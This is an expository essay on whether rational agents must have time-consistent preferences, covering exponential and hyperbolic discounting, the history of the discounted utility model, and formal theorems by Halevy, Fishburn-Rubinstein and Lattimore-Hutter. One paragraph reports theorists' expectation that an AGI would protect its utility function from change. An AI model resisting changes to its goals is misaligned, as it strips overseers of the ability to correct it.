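# Must rational agents have time-consistent preferences? Discounting, changing preferences and the fixed utility function in AI theory

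## What time-consistent preferences are, and where AI theory assumes them

An agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program) has time-consistent preferences if the plan it thinks best today still looks best to it when the time comes to act. Suppose someone decides on Sunday to get up at six on Monday, but at six on Monday would rather sleep. If nothing has changed except the time, their preferences are not time-consistent. Economists usually build time consistency into their models through the way the agent weighs later benefits against earlier ones, and many AI theorists have adopted the economists' picture of a rational agent. People disagree about whether rationality itself requires time consistency.

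The proviso that nothing has changed matters because a family that plans a picnic and calls it off when it rains has not been inconsistent. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, a paper on AI agents, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) handle such cases with conditional plans, which they call policies. A policy gives an action for every history the agent might meet. A family whose plan was "picnic if dry, museum if wet" follows it by going to the museum when it rains. A time-inconsistent agent reaches a history its plan covered and does something other than what it planned.

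### Utility and discounting

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (Hausman 2023) shows how to make one. Jill lists everything she might choose on lined paper, putting things she prefers on higher rows and things she is indifferent between on the same row. Any numbering of the rows that increases up the page is a utility function for Jill. Saying that she maximises utility means only that she takes the highest item she can get, not that she is trying to collect a pleasure or substance called utility.

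Bare rank is too thin for choices over time, where an agent has to weigh a large benefit later against a smaller one soon. Models of such choices therefore use utilities whose sizes matter as well as their order, and multiply each by a weight that depends on when it arrives. The schedule of weights is the agent's discount function. The philosopher Craig Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, compares it to an exchange rate, with the future as the foreign country. His example is Homer, who will give up a donut today only in return for two tomorrow. Homer's weight on today is 1 and his weight on tomorrow is 1/2. If a donut is worth one unit when he eats it, two donuts today are worth 2 to him now, one on each day 1.5, and two tomorrow only 1. The general formula for discounted utility is

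U = D(0)u₀ + D(1)u₁ + D(2)u₂ + …

where u₁ is the utility that arrives one period from now, D(1) is the weight on it, and so on.

The weight the formula gives an outcome depends only on when it occurs, so Homer has to discount holidays as steeply as donuts. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the economic research, point out that the model also cannot express a preference for a steady life over one with large ups and downs and the same discounted total.

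So far D can be any schedule of weights. Exponential discounting requires the agent to take off the same proportion in every period, so that D(t) = δ^t for some number δ, usually between 0 and 1. If Homer discounts exponentially and gives tomorrow a weight of 1/2, he must give the day after 1/4 and the day after that 1/8. Economists took this form from a model that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Hyperbolic discounting is steep over short delays and flatter over long ones. Its simplest version is D(t) = 1/(1+t), with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so it gives tomorrow the same weight as Homer does but gives the day after 1/3 instead of 1/4.

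### An agent that changes its mind on Tuesday

The following example comes from Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. An agent discounts by 1/(1+t), where t is the number of days until a payment arrives. On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it will have a choice between 16 on the spot and 30 on Wednesday. (Treat the amounts as utilities.)

| Day on which the agent compares them | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | It prefers |
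|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | 30 on Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | 16 on Tuesday |

On Monday the agent hopes that it will wait, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. It has learned nothing new, and the amounts and dates of the payments haven't changed.

The value of a unit on Wednesday relative to one on Tuesday has changed. Seen from Monday, a unit on Wednesday is worth two thirds of a unit on Tuesday (1/3 divided by 1/2), so the agent prefers a Wednesday payment to 16 on Tuesday if the payment is more than 24. Seen from Tuesday, a unit on Wednesday is worth only half a unit on Tuesday, so the payment has to be more than 32. The agent therefore reverses its choice when the Wednesday payment is 30, or any other amount between 24 and 32. Outside that range it makes the same choice on both days, turning down 20 and waiting for 40. Seen from thirty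 days before that Tuesday, a unit on Wednesday is worth 31/32 of a unit on Tuesday, so the extra day's wait makes almost no difference.

An exponential discounter never reverses in this way, because the passing of a day multiplies both values by the same number, 1/δ, and so cannot change their order. On Monday it compares 16δ with 30δ², and on Tuesday it compares 16 with 30δ. If δ = 1/2, the values are 8 and 7.5 on Monday and 16 and 15 on Tuesday, so the agent plans to take the 16 and does. If δ = 2/3, they are about 10.7 and 13.3 on Monday and 16 and 20 on Tuesday, so it plans to wait and does.

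An exponential discounter need not be patient or prudent. An agent with δ = 1/100 cares about almost nothing beyond today, yet it never reverses its preferences. As Callender observes, such an agent will stick to its plans even if they lead to certain ruin.

The agent also has to keep the same δ. Frederick and colleagues add this condition in a footnote, and the Tuesday choice shows why. An agent that uses δ = 2/3 on Monday and δ = 1/2 on Tuesday discounts exponentially on both days, but on Monday it prefers to wait (13.3 against 10.7) and on Tuesday it takes the 16 (16 against 15). *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents whose δ changes in this way ("geometric" is another word for exponential). An agent that becomes more short-sighted one step later may no longer want to carry out its plan.

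### Time consistency, stationarity and time invariance

Discounting exponentially is therefore not quite the same as having time-consistent preferences. In *Time Consistency*, the economist Yoram Halevy (2015) uses three conditions to explain how the two are related.

A time-consistent agent ranks dated payments in the same order whenever it considers them. On both Monday and Tuesday, an agent with a constant daily discount factor of δ = 2/3 prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday.

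Stationarity is a property of an agent's preferences at a single moment. If those preferences are stationary, adding the same delay to two payments never changes which one the agent prefers. Frederick and colleagues give a typical violation, in which someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. This person holds both preferences at once, about different pairs of payments, and has not yet changed their mind.

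Time invariance means that the agent treats a given delay the same way whatever the date or its own age. Halevy speaks of "stopwatch time", where the agent restarts the watch each time it evaluates its options. The hyperbolic agent in the example satisfies time invariance because it weighs "now against tomorrow" on Tuesday exactly as it did on Monday, while a person who grows more patient with age violates it.

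An exponential discounter with a constant δ meets all three conditions, which makes them easy to run together. Other agents pull them apart.

| Agent | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses δ^t with the same δ every day | yes | yes | yes |
| Uses 1/(1+t) afresh every day | no | yes | no |
| Uses δ = 2/3 on Monday and δ = 1/2 on Tuesday | yes | no | no |
| Counts payments up to Friday in full and later ones not at all | no | no | yes |

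The agent that stops caring after Friday has a small version of what Lattimore and Hutter call a fixed lifetime. On Monday it prefers 30 on Friday to 16 on Thursday, but prefers 16 on Friday to 30 on Saturday, so delaying both options by a day reverses its preference. It is still time-consistent, because it keeps both preferences all week. Halevy proves that any two of the conditions imply the third, so no row of the table can have exactly two "yes" entries.

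Stationarity can also fail for reasons unrelated to impatience. In his blog post *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows that she will have some in nine days. She prefers wine today to no wine today, and prefers no wine in ten days to wine in ten days. This violates stationarity, but when day ten comes she will still prefer no wine that day. Schwarz concludes that time consistency, unlike stationarity, has some intuitive appeal as a standard of rationality. The example seems to support him, and it means that a failure of stationarity is not by itself evidence that an agent will disagree with its later self.

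### What the economists' definition of rationality covers

Textbook economics calls an agent rational if its preferences are complete and transitive and it chooses what it ranks highest. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that ranks cherries at least as high as blueberries, and blueberries at least as high as strawberries, also ranks cherries at least as high as strawberries. This definition doesn't restrict what the agent likes. Hausman remarks that a man who prefers a side dish of mouse droppings to carrots is not irrational under this model, unless he also prefers being healthy.

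The agent that takes the 16 on Tuesday passes this test. On Monday its formula assigns a number to every dated payment, so its ranking of the payments is complete and transitive, and it would choose the payment with the larger number if the choice were open. The same holds on Tuesday. The two rankings conflict, but the test applies to each separately. In his formal set-up, Halevy gives the agent a complete and transitive ranking for each date, and has to state any link between the dates as an additional condition. Miller and Yampolskiy accordingly hold that time-inconsistent preferences are compatible with rationality as economists define it.

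If the agent held Monday's and Tuesday's rankings at once, it would contradict itself by ranking Wednesday's 30 both above and below Tuesday's 16. But it holds them on different days, so calling it irrational requires the premise that an agent's rankings on different days must agree, and the minimal definition does not contain that premise. Economists commonly assume that preferences are stable. Hausman lists this among the assumptions they add to the axioms, usually without stating them, and thinks it serves mainly to make the theory usable. He allows that rationality may require some stability, but sees "nothing irrational in changing one's preferences".

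The agent could still be irrational, because the minimal definition is weak. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a person who is indifferent to anything that happens on a future Tuesday, however painful. This person would also meet the definition, so long as the rest of their preferences fit. Hausman thinks that such a preference is probably irrational. Rationality may require more than completeness and transitivity, and time consistency may be one of the further requirements, but that would need an argument.

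### A fixed rule and a fixed ranking

A "fixed utility function" can mean a fixed rule for valuing payments or a fixed ranking of dated payments, and the hyperbolic agent has only the first. Every day it divides each payment by one plus the number of days until the payment arrives. Because those delays shrink as time passes, the same rule can rank the same dated payments differently on a later day, as happens on Tuesday.

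To keep Monday's ranking, the agent would have to go on giving Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3 after Monday was over. On Tuesday it would then value the payments at 8 and 10, and wait. But counted from Tuesday, those weights follow the formula 1/(2+t), not 1/(1+t), so the agent would have to change its discounting rule to keep its ranking. An exponential discounter with a constant δ can keep both.

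A fixed ranking is compatible with varied behaviour. Someone who drinks coffee with breakfast and beer after mowing the lawn need not have changed preferences during the day, because one ranking covers both choices if it ranks fully described situations and not just drinks. Redescribing the options in a similar way does not make the hyperbolic agent time-consistent. If "16 at once" and "16 after a day" are treated as different goods, the agent's preferences over those goods never change, but this only redescribes the fixed rule. The agent would still want on Monday to receive Wednesday's payment and on Tuesday to receive Tuesday's.

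### The assumption in theories of AI

Theories of rational AI often model an agent as maximising one stable utility function. According to Miller and Yampolskiy, theorists of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) borrow utility functions from economics because they expect an AGI to be rational from the start or to make itself rational. Some of these theorists, following Stephen Omohundro, also expect an AGI to protect its utility function from change. Miller and Yampolskiy object that rationality does not imply time consistency.

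In formal work on AI agents, time consistency comes from a choice the modeller makes. The agent's designer selects the discount function, as *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) notes. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) obtains time consistency by giving the agent a fixed finite lifetime, and attributes time inconsistency to bad planning by an agent that wrongly anticipates its own actions. That diagnosis does not fit the hyperbolic agent, which could predict on Monday, with complete accuracy, that it will take the 16 and still wish it were going to wait. Lattimore and Hutter are willing to call an agent rational even when its discount function is time-inconsistent. It remains open whether a fuller account of rationality than the economists' minimal one would require an agent to keep one ranking over time,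 or whether the stable utility function is an assumption that theorists add.

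## The historical record: how exponential discounting became the standard

Miller and Yampolskiy claim that the exponential discount function follows neither from rationality nor from observed behaviour, and that economists chose it because it kept the mathematics easy. Their evidence is a remark by Paul Samuelson about the "arbitrariness" of his assumptions. If they are right, AI theorists who take the function from economics are using one chosen for mathematical convenience. Samuelson's paper supports them, but later economists gave other reasons for the same function.

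### Before Samuelson

The economists who first wrote formulas for choice over time would have criticized almost every exponential discounter. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons proposed a rule for spreading goods over several days, based on how much pleasure a little more would add on each day, how likely the person was to get it, and how much the person cared about later pleasures compared with present ones. Callender illustrates the rule with two pieces of cake. A second piece on the same day gives less pleasure than the first, which favours eating one a day. A high risk that the cake will be gone tomorrow favours eating both now, and so does caring little about tomorrow. Jevons thought the risk was a good reason to eat both now, but that caring little about tomorrow was a bad one. He wrote that time itself would have no influence on a being of "perfect good sense and foresight".

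Arthur Pigou later blamed discounting on a defective "telescopic faculty" that makes future pleasures look small, and Frank Ramsey, in 1928, blamed a weakness of imagination. They objected to all discounting, so they would have thought an exponential discounter who halves the value of a reward for each year of delay as mistaken as a hyperbolic discounter. The only exponential discounter they could approve of has δ = 1 and gives every date full weight. That agent is also time-consistent, but for a different reason from the one economists now give.

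Irving Fisher, unlike some of his contemporaries, thought impatience could be "partly rational", because poverty makes present needs more pressing. John Rae, who opened the subject in 1834, had explained saving by several factors, including self-restraint, the wish to leave something to one's family and the uncertainty of life. He noted that sailors and soldiers, whose work is dangerous, spend freely. According to Frederick and colleagues, Samuelson compressed all these factors into a single number, the discount rate.

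### Samuelson's five pages

Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that the title of Samuelson's 1937 article, *A Note on Measurement of Utility*, describes Samuelson's real aim. What people buy reveals how they rank baskets of goods, but any set of numbers that rises with the ranking fits their purchases equally well. Samuelson wanted numbers whose differences also mean something, so that an observer could work out how much an extra dollar is worth to someone at different levels of spending. He proposed to find them by watching how a person spends a sum of money over time.

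The person receives the sum at the start and spends it over a fixed period, while whatever remains earns interest at a rate r. Prices and tastes stay the same. Samuelson supposed that the person maximises

∫₀ᵇ U(x) e^(−πt) dt

where b is the end of the period, x is the rate of spending at time t, U(x) is the utility of spending at that rate, and π is the discount rate. (The factor e^(−πt) is δ^t written for continuous time.) The best plan then satisfies

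U′(x) = λ e^((π − r)t)

where U′(x) is the utility that a little more spending would add and λ is a constant.

Suppose interest is 10% a year and the person does not discount at all. A dollar saved today becomes $1.10 next year, so if the person's plan is the best one, the last dollar spent next year must add 1/1.10, or about 91%, of the utility that the last dollar spent today adds. An observer who sees the person spend $100 today and $120 next year can conclude that an extra dollar is worth about 91% as much to them at $120 as at $100. Seeing what the person spends in more years would let the observer work out more of the function U.

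This works only if the observer knows how the person discounts, because different weights would yield a different U from the same spending. Samuelson therefore assumed that people discount in some simple, regular way known to the observer. "For simplicity" he made the discount rate constant "in the first instance", and Fiévet remarks that a reader may never find a later instance where it varies. Samuelson suggested measuring the discount rate by varying the interest rate until the person spends evenly over time, at which point π equals r.

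Miller and Yampolskiy quote Samuelson's remark about arbitrariness, which appears on the same page as "for simplicity". Near the end of the article, Samuelson went further and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise an integral of this form at all. He doubted that satisfaction at each instant depends only on consumption at that instant, and that people try to maximise a discounted sum of such satisfactions. Those doubts apply equally to an agent that discounts a sum of utilities by 1/(1+t). "For simplicity" is better evidence for Miller and Yampolskiy than the remark they quote, because it concerns the constant rate in particular.

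Samuelson also noticed that the person in his model would be time-consistent. He introduced this as "a less important point", meaning that the results stay the same if the person discounts afresh from each new moment instead of once at the start. The property was useful to him because it lets an observer treat the whole record of spending as the result of one plan. Fiévet thinks that he thereby brought rationality into the analysis of choice over time. This seems too strong, because in the sentences she quotes, Samuelson describes how his equations behave and doesn't criticise anyone whose choices fail to fit them.

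He "disavowed" any connection between utility in his sense and any concept of welfare, and thought economists should be impatient with the idea of drawing ethical judgments of policy from such an exercise.

Economists adopted the model almost at once anyway, to describe behaviour and to set standards for public policy, such as in cost-benefit analysis. Frederick and colleagues conclude that it became dominant largely because it was simple and resembled the compound interest formula, not because research had shown it was valid.

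### Strotz on abandoned plans

The model's reputation as a standard of rationality came later, and Callender traces it to Robert Strotz. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over a period, choosing the plan that looks best at the start. The person learns nothing new but is free to reconsider. Strotz found that if the weight they give a pleasure depends on how far off it is, they will generally depart from the plan unless they discount at a constant rate.

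Callender quotes the historian German Loewe, who wrote that after Strotz exponential discounting was no longer an arbitrary or convenient choice and had become "the rational standard in intertemporal choice". Strotz himself was more permissive. He wrote that it is *not* rational to obey an old plan merely because it once looked best, and he saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who is at odds with himself over time. But he did require a rational person to foresee the conflict and either bind himself in advance or choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. His examples of binding are Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. By this standard, an agent that will take the 16 on Tuesday is rational if it knows this on Monday and plans accordingly, but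 makes a mistake if it counts on waiting.

Strotz also wrote that the constant rate needed a rationale, and he proposed upbringing. He supposed that most people are born giving too much weight to near pleasures, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. The training changes some people's tastes, while others only learn to behave consistently and occasionally lapse into "splurges, binges, and extravagances". This might explain why people discount at a constant rate, but it gives them no reason to do so. Strotz asked whether society ought to teach constant discounting but did not settle the question. He regarded a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", whose interests are as hard to weigh against each other as those of different people.

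Economists needed another premise to get from his theorem to a requirement of rationality. In Callender's reconstruction, the premise is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences reverse merely because time passes, and that by its own standards the agent should not want to be exploited. The theorem does not establish how much such an agent stands to lose from exploitation.

### Koopmans's axioms and the textbooks

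Tjalling Koopmans gave the model a different kind of support in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), which starts from conditions on how an agent ranks infinitely long programmes of consumption. The ranking must be continuous, be sensitive to what the agent consumes, and have a best and a worst programme. What the agent consumes in one period must not affect how it compares options in another. The ranking must also be stationary. In Koopmans's version, as Schwarz explains, this means that putting the same item at the front of two programmes never changes which one the agent prefers. Frederick and colleagues describe the result as a derivation of Samuelson's model from "superficially plausible" axioms.

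Koopmans stressed that the conditions imply impatience. He showed that, at least for broad classes of programmes, an agent that meets them must prefer to have satisfactions sooner, so over an infinite future it cannot live up to Jevons's ideal. Other economists argued for impatience more directly. If savings earn interest and later pleasures count in full, the agent always does better by waiting a little longer, so it never consumes anything. Koopmans called this the paradox of the "indefinitely postponed splurge". Frederick and colleagues reply that the argument assumes an endless life and a person who hardly tires of extra consumption.

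According to Frederick and colleagues, Koopmans never argued that the model was plausible as psychology or as a norm. He admitted that the condition separating one period from another was not very realistic, because goods in different periods can complement each other. Samuelson had made the same admission in 1952, observing that the wine he drank yesterday and will drink tomorrow affects how he trades wine against milk today. Koopmans's function may not have been meant for individuals. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, it represents the preferences of a social planner. His conditions also concern a ranking made at one time, so they imply time consistency only when combined with time invariance.

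Many other derivations followed. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein published one of the best known in 1982, with five axioms. The first four are common and guarantee a well-defined utility function, and the fifth, stationarity, makes the discounting exponential. In a 2016 textbook, Sanjit Dhami called them "axioms of rationality for time discounting". Callender explains the label by analogy with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived that theory from axioms in the 1940s, and many economists and philosophers regard those axioms as requirements of rationality.

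The analogy between discounted utility and expected utility is weaker than it appears. Deriving a formula from axioms shows which preferences it represents, but not whether a rational agent must have them. Many people find the axioms of expected utility compelling even when they violate them. Frederick and colleagues observe that departures from discounted utility, by contrast, often need not violate any principle that people think they should uphold.

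### The argument from interest rates

An agent that can borrow and lend freely at a constant interest rate has a reason to discount money exponentially, whatever its tastes. Miller and Yampolskiy give the derivation. At an interest rate of i per period, an agent can turn X now into X(1+i)^t after t periods, or borrow X now and repay that amount later. It should therefore be indifferent between X now and Y in t periods when

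X = Y / (1+i)^t

which is exponential discounting with δ = 1/(1+i).

If the interest rate is 10% a year, even a very impatient agent choosing between 100 now and 130 in two years should take the 130, because it can borrow about 107 against it and spend that today. The same reasoning removes the reversal in the Monday and Tuesday example if the payments are money. At 1% interest a day, the agent can sell a claim to 30 on Wednesday for about 29.70 on Tuesday, so it has no reason to settle for 16. The reversal arises when the amounts are utilities, as the example assumed, because nobody can borrow against future pleasure.

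The interest rate therefore doesn't determine how an agent discounts utility, and Strotz warned in a footnote against confusing the two. The discount weight on a date, multiplied by the utility of an extra dollar then relative to an extra dollar now, must match the market. An agent can make this product match by changing how much it spends at each date, without changing its discount weights.

Suppose an agent weights utility in years zero, one and two by 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and faces 10% interest. Its best plan is to spend so that the last dollar in year two yields roughly 1.36 times as much utility as the last dollar in year one. When year one arrives, the weights on years one and two become 1 and 1/2, and the agent now wants the ratio to be roughly 1.82. It therefore abandons its plan and moves spending from year two to year one, even though it has discounted *money* at a constant 10% throughout.

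Even for money, the argument holds only in some markets. An agent that cannot borrow, or that pays more to borrow than it earns by lending, may have to choose between payments partly according to when it wants to spend. The discounting is also exponential only because the market's interest rate is constant. Compound interest is a good model for valuing dated payments in such a market, but this does not justify Samuelson's assumption that a person discounts utility at a constant rate. His equations distinguish the two rates, using r for interest and π for utility.

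### How far the tractability claim holds

Miller and Yampolskiy's claim is right about 1937, by Samuelson's own account, but it doesn't fully explain why economists use the function now. They can defend exponential discounting by citing Fishburn and Rubinstein's axioms, or by arguing that an agent loses something when it abandons its plans. These defences may fail, but showing that they do would require arguing that rational agents can violate stationarity, or that abandoning a plan need not be a fault. Samuelson's reasons for choosing a constant rate are not relevant to either point.

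Exponential discounting may be rational even if economists adopted it because it was easy to use. But in that case, its presence in thousands of models is not a sign that thousands of economists examined it and found it rational, so the history undermines an appeal to consensus. Strotz and Koopmans drew modest conclusions from their theorems, but later writers can draw stronger ones if they can defend the premises they add.

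## Theorems: which ways of discounting are time-consistent

Strotz's theorem covers only agents whose discounting depends solely on how far off a reward is. Without that restriction the theorem would be false, because the agent that stops caring after Friday is time-consistent but doesn't discount exponentially.

### Any two conditions imply the third

The pair (x, s) denotes a payment of x on date s, and (x, s) ∼ₜ (y, r) means that an agent considering the matter on date t is indifferent between x on date s and y on date r. Halevy distinguishes three conditions, which can be stated in this notation. They apply to all amounts, dates and delays k, so long as no payment date has already passed.

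| Condition | If (x, s) ∼ₜ (y, r), then also | What moves by k |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | (x, s+k) ∼ₜ (y, r+k) | the payments |
| Time consistency | (x, s) ∼ₜ₊ₖ (y, r) | the date of evaluation |
| Time invariance | (x, s+k) ∼ₜ₊ₖ (y, r+k) | both |

In each condition, the right-hand indifference also implies the left-hand one. The definitions can use indifference alone because, if an agent prefers more to less and sooner to later, its indifferences determine its preferences.

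The proof that any two conditions imply the third takes a few lines. Start each time from (x, s) ∼ₜ (y, r).

- Given stationarity and time invariance: by time invariance, (x, s+k) ∼ₜ₊ₖ (y, r+k). By stationarity, the agent on date t+k stays indifferent if both payments move k earlier, so (x, s) ∼ₜ₊ₖ (y, r). This is time consistency.
- Given stationarity and time consistency: by stationarity, (x, s+k) ∼ₜ (y, r+k). By time consistency, the same holds on date t+k. This is time invariance.
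- Given time consistency and time invariance: by time invariance, (x, s+k) ∼ₜ₊ₖ (y, r+k). By time consistency, the same held on date t. This is stationarity.

The hyperbolic agent with weights 1/(1+t) is time-invariant but not time-consistent. On Monday it is indifferent between 16 that day and 32 on Tuesday. Because it is time-invariant, on Tuesday it will be indifferent between 16 that day and 32 on Wednesday. If it were time-consistent, it would already be indifferent between those two options on Monday, but on Monday it is indifferent between 16 on Tuesday and only 24 on Wednesday.

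So a failure of stationarity proves that an agent is time-inconsistent only if the agent is also time-invariant. Halevy remarks that most of the literature has assumed time invariance without stating it. Researchers often use the term "preference reversal" for people who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but would wait the extra day if both sums were a month away. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Choice Over Time*, a survey of theory and experiments, object that the label fits only if present and future preferences are linked, for example if someone who now prefers one apple in a year to two apples in a year and a day will still have that preference when the year is up. They think it "far from clear" that this is a good assumption, and many people in Halevy's experiment were not time-invariant.

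Someone who does not discount exponentially has to give up either time consistency or time invariance, and the proof does not establish which one they should give up. They could stick to their plans and let their preferences depend on the date, or they could discount from each new day in the same way and abandon some of their earlier plans. They are irrational only if rationality requires both conditions, which needs a separate argument. Philosophers have argued for time invariance as a norm, but the proof contains no such argument.

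Schwarz thinks that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks. His wine drinker prefers wine to no wine today, but on day ten, having had wine the evening before, she prefers no wine. She violates time invariance, although only the surrounding days have changed. Halevy writes in a footnote that he imposes no separability restrictions, which means he does not assume that a payment's value is independent of what happens on other dates. Schwarz replies that this is false. The proof itself still seems valid, because it holds if each payment is the only thing that happens. But few real choices are like that, and anyone who applies the result to wine or holidays has to assume that the surrounding days make no difference. Schwarz argues that if preferences range over whole histories, including past days, time invariance and time consistency no longer imply stationarity.

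### Fishburn and Rubinstein's five axioms

Fishburn and Rubinstein's 1982 theorem is about how an agent, on a given day, ranks options that each consist of one payment on one date. Manzini and Mariotti's restatement, which leaves out losses, has five axioms.

- Order: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Monotonicity: on any given date, a larger payment is better.
- Continuity: the ranking has no sudden jumps as amounts and dates change.
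- Impatience: a positive payment is better sooner, while the date of a payment of zero doesn't matter.
- Stationarity: the first condition in the table above.

An agent that satisfies all five ranks payments as if it valued x on date t at δ^t u(x), for some increasing function u.

To see how stationarity makes the discounting exponential, suppose that an agent values x on date t at D(t)u(x), with any weights that start from D(0) = 1. Find an amount x today and an amount y tomorrow between which it is indifferent, so that u(x) = D(1)u(y). By stationarity it is still indifferent if both arrive t days later, so D(t)u(x) = D(t+1)u(y). Dividing the second equation by the first gives

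D(t+1) = D(1) × D(t)

The agent therefore takes off the same proportion each day, and D(t) = D(1)^t.

Fishburn and Rubinstein also proved a theorem that replaces stationarity with a weaker condition: if x on date t is as good as y on date s, and y on date r is as good as z on date t, then x on date r is as good as z on date s. This gives the general form D(t)u(x), where the weight D(t) falls as t increases, and so covers hyperbolic discounters too. Manzini and Mariotti do not find the weaker condition much more compelling than stationarity.

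They also point out that δ in the first theorem can be any number between 0 and 1, provided that u changes to suit, which people who apply the theorem often neglect. On Monday, an agent with δ = 1/2 and u(x) = x values a payment of 16 on Tuesday at 8 and a payment of 30 on Wednesday at 7.5. With δ = 1/4 and u(x) = x², the values are 64 and 56.25. These are the squares of the first two values, and squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so both formulas rank every pair of payments the same way. One could even take logarithms and describe the agent as subtracting a fixed amount for each day of delay. We therefore cannot infer how impatient a stationary agent is from its choices between single payments unless we know u from elsewhere. We can infer it from choices between sums of payments, because squaring each value can change which sum is larger. For example, 3 + 3 is more than 5,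 but 9 + 9 is less than 25.

### Whether stationarity has any appeal of its own

Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, doubts that stationarity is very intuitive, and tests Koopmans's version of it. Suppose someone prefers fish, vegetables, fish on three successive days to vegetables, fish, vegetables. Stationarity requires them to keep this preference whatever they eat the day before. The preprint, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, considers someone who eats fish the day before and never wants fish twice in a row. They would now prefer the sequence that starts with vegetables. The second fish need not taste any worse than the first; they may simply like their meals to alternate, and it is hard to call that irrational.

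The example is a good objection to Koopmans's axiom, but not to a constant discount rate in particular. Any agent that adds up meals with falling weights, and prefers the first sequence, must like fish more than vegetables. It will then still prefer the first sequence after any earlier meal, whether it discounts hyperbolically or exponentially. The fish eater rejects valuing each day separately, which Samuelson and Koopmans had already admitted was unrealistic.

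A better test of the constant rate is a single job that can wait. Suppose someone would rather mend a fence next week than today. If their preferences are stationary, they would also rather mend it in two weeks than next week, and in three weeks than in two, so no week is best. A person who wants to do it next week and no later violates stationarity. Nobody would object if next week will be drier. If they prefer next week only because it isn't today, they do look like they're procrastinating, but probably because we expect them to put it off again next week. That expectation assumes time invariance. If they do mend the fence next week, it is hard to fault the original preference.

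This supports Callender's view that stationarity has little normative force apart from its link with preference reversals. Manzini and Mariotti also find no very strong justification for stationarity as a description or as a norm. Fishburn and Rubinstein themselves wrote that they knew of "no persuasive argument" for it as a claim about psychology.

### Discount weights that change with age

Lattimore and Hutter do without the assumption that an agent applies the same formula every day. At each age k, their agent has a list of weights, which they call a discount vector. Its entry dₖ(t) is the weight that the agent at age k puts on a reward at time t, so at age k it values a series of rewards r at

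dₖ(k)r(k) + dₖ(k+1)r(k+1) + dₖ(k+2)r(k+2) + …

The lists for different ages can be completely different, so they can describe people who care mostly about the present when young and plan further ahead as they grow older. Sliding discounting is the special case in which dₖ(t) depends only on t − k, the delay from the present.

Lattimore and Hutter call a set of lists of weights time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the policy that is best by the weights at one age is also best by the weights at any other age, from the later of the two ages onwards. The definition covers every possible environment because an inconsistent agent may keep to its plans in some of them. The agent that takes the 16 on Tuesday, for example, reverses its choice only when the Wednesday payment lies between 24 and 32, so it would never break a plan in a world without such payments.

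Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, ran into this in a simulation. Their agents could take a reward of 4 at any step or hold out for six steps to get 1,000. The exponential agents never departed from their plans. The hyperbolic agents, with weights 1/(1+κt), did so at just one of the eleven values of κ that the researchers tried. (They report that the agents became more far-sighted as κ rose, when the formula implies the opposite, so the particular value may not mean much.)

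The characterisation theorem identifies all the consistent rules. An agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for every t from k onwards.

In other words, each later list has to be a rescaling of what remains of the first.

One direction of the proof is easy. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the best policy doesn't change. For the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter use an environment with only two options, a reward at time t₁ or a reward at time t₂. They choose reward sizes that make the agent at age 1 exactly indifferent. If the agent at age k weighed t₁ against t₂ in a different ratio, it would strictly prefer one of the rewards, and a small change to the amounts could then make the agent choose differently at the two ages. A consistent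 agent must therefore keep the same ratio between the weights of every pair of future times, which means its weights at later ages are a rescaling of the original ones.

Strotz's result follows. If discounting is sliding, write D(n) for the weight on a reward n steps away. At age 2, a reward at time t is t − 2 steps away, and at age 1 it was t − 1 steps away, so the theorem requires

D(t − 2) = α₂ × D(t − 1) for every t from 2 onwards.

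Each weight is thus the previous one divided by the same number α₂. With δ = 1/α₂, this gives D(1) = δD(0), D(2) = δ²D(0) and so on, which is exponential discounting. (If α₂ = 1, the agent doesn't discount at all.)

### Which rules pass

The next table applies the theorem to six rules. The two columns before the verdict give the weight of a reward on day 3 divided by the weight of a reward on day 2, first as the agent sees it on day 1 and then on day 2.

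| Rule | Weight on day k for a reward on day t | Seen from day 1 | Seen from day 2 | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric (exponential), δ = 1/2 | (1/2)^(t−k) | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| No discounting | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Fixed lifetime ending after day 2 | 1 if t ≤ 2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Sliding horizon of two days | 1 if t − k < 2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Sliding hyperbolic | 1/(1 + t − k) | 2/3 | 1/2 | no |
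| Hyperbolic from a fixed start on day 1 | 1/t | 2/3 | 2/3 | yes |

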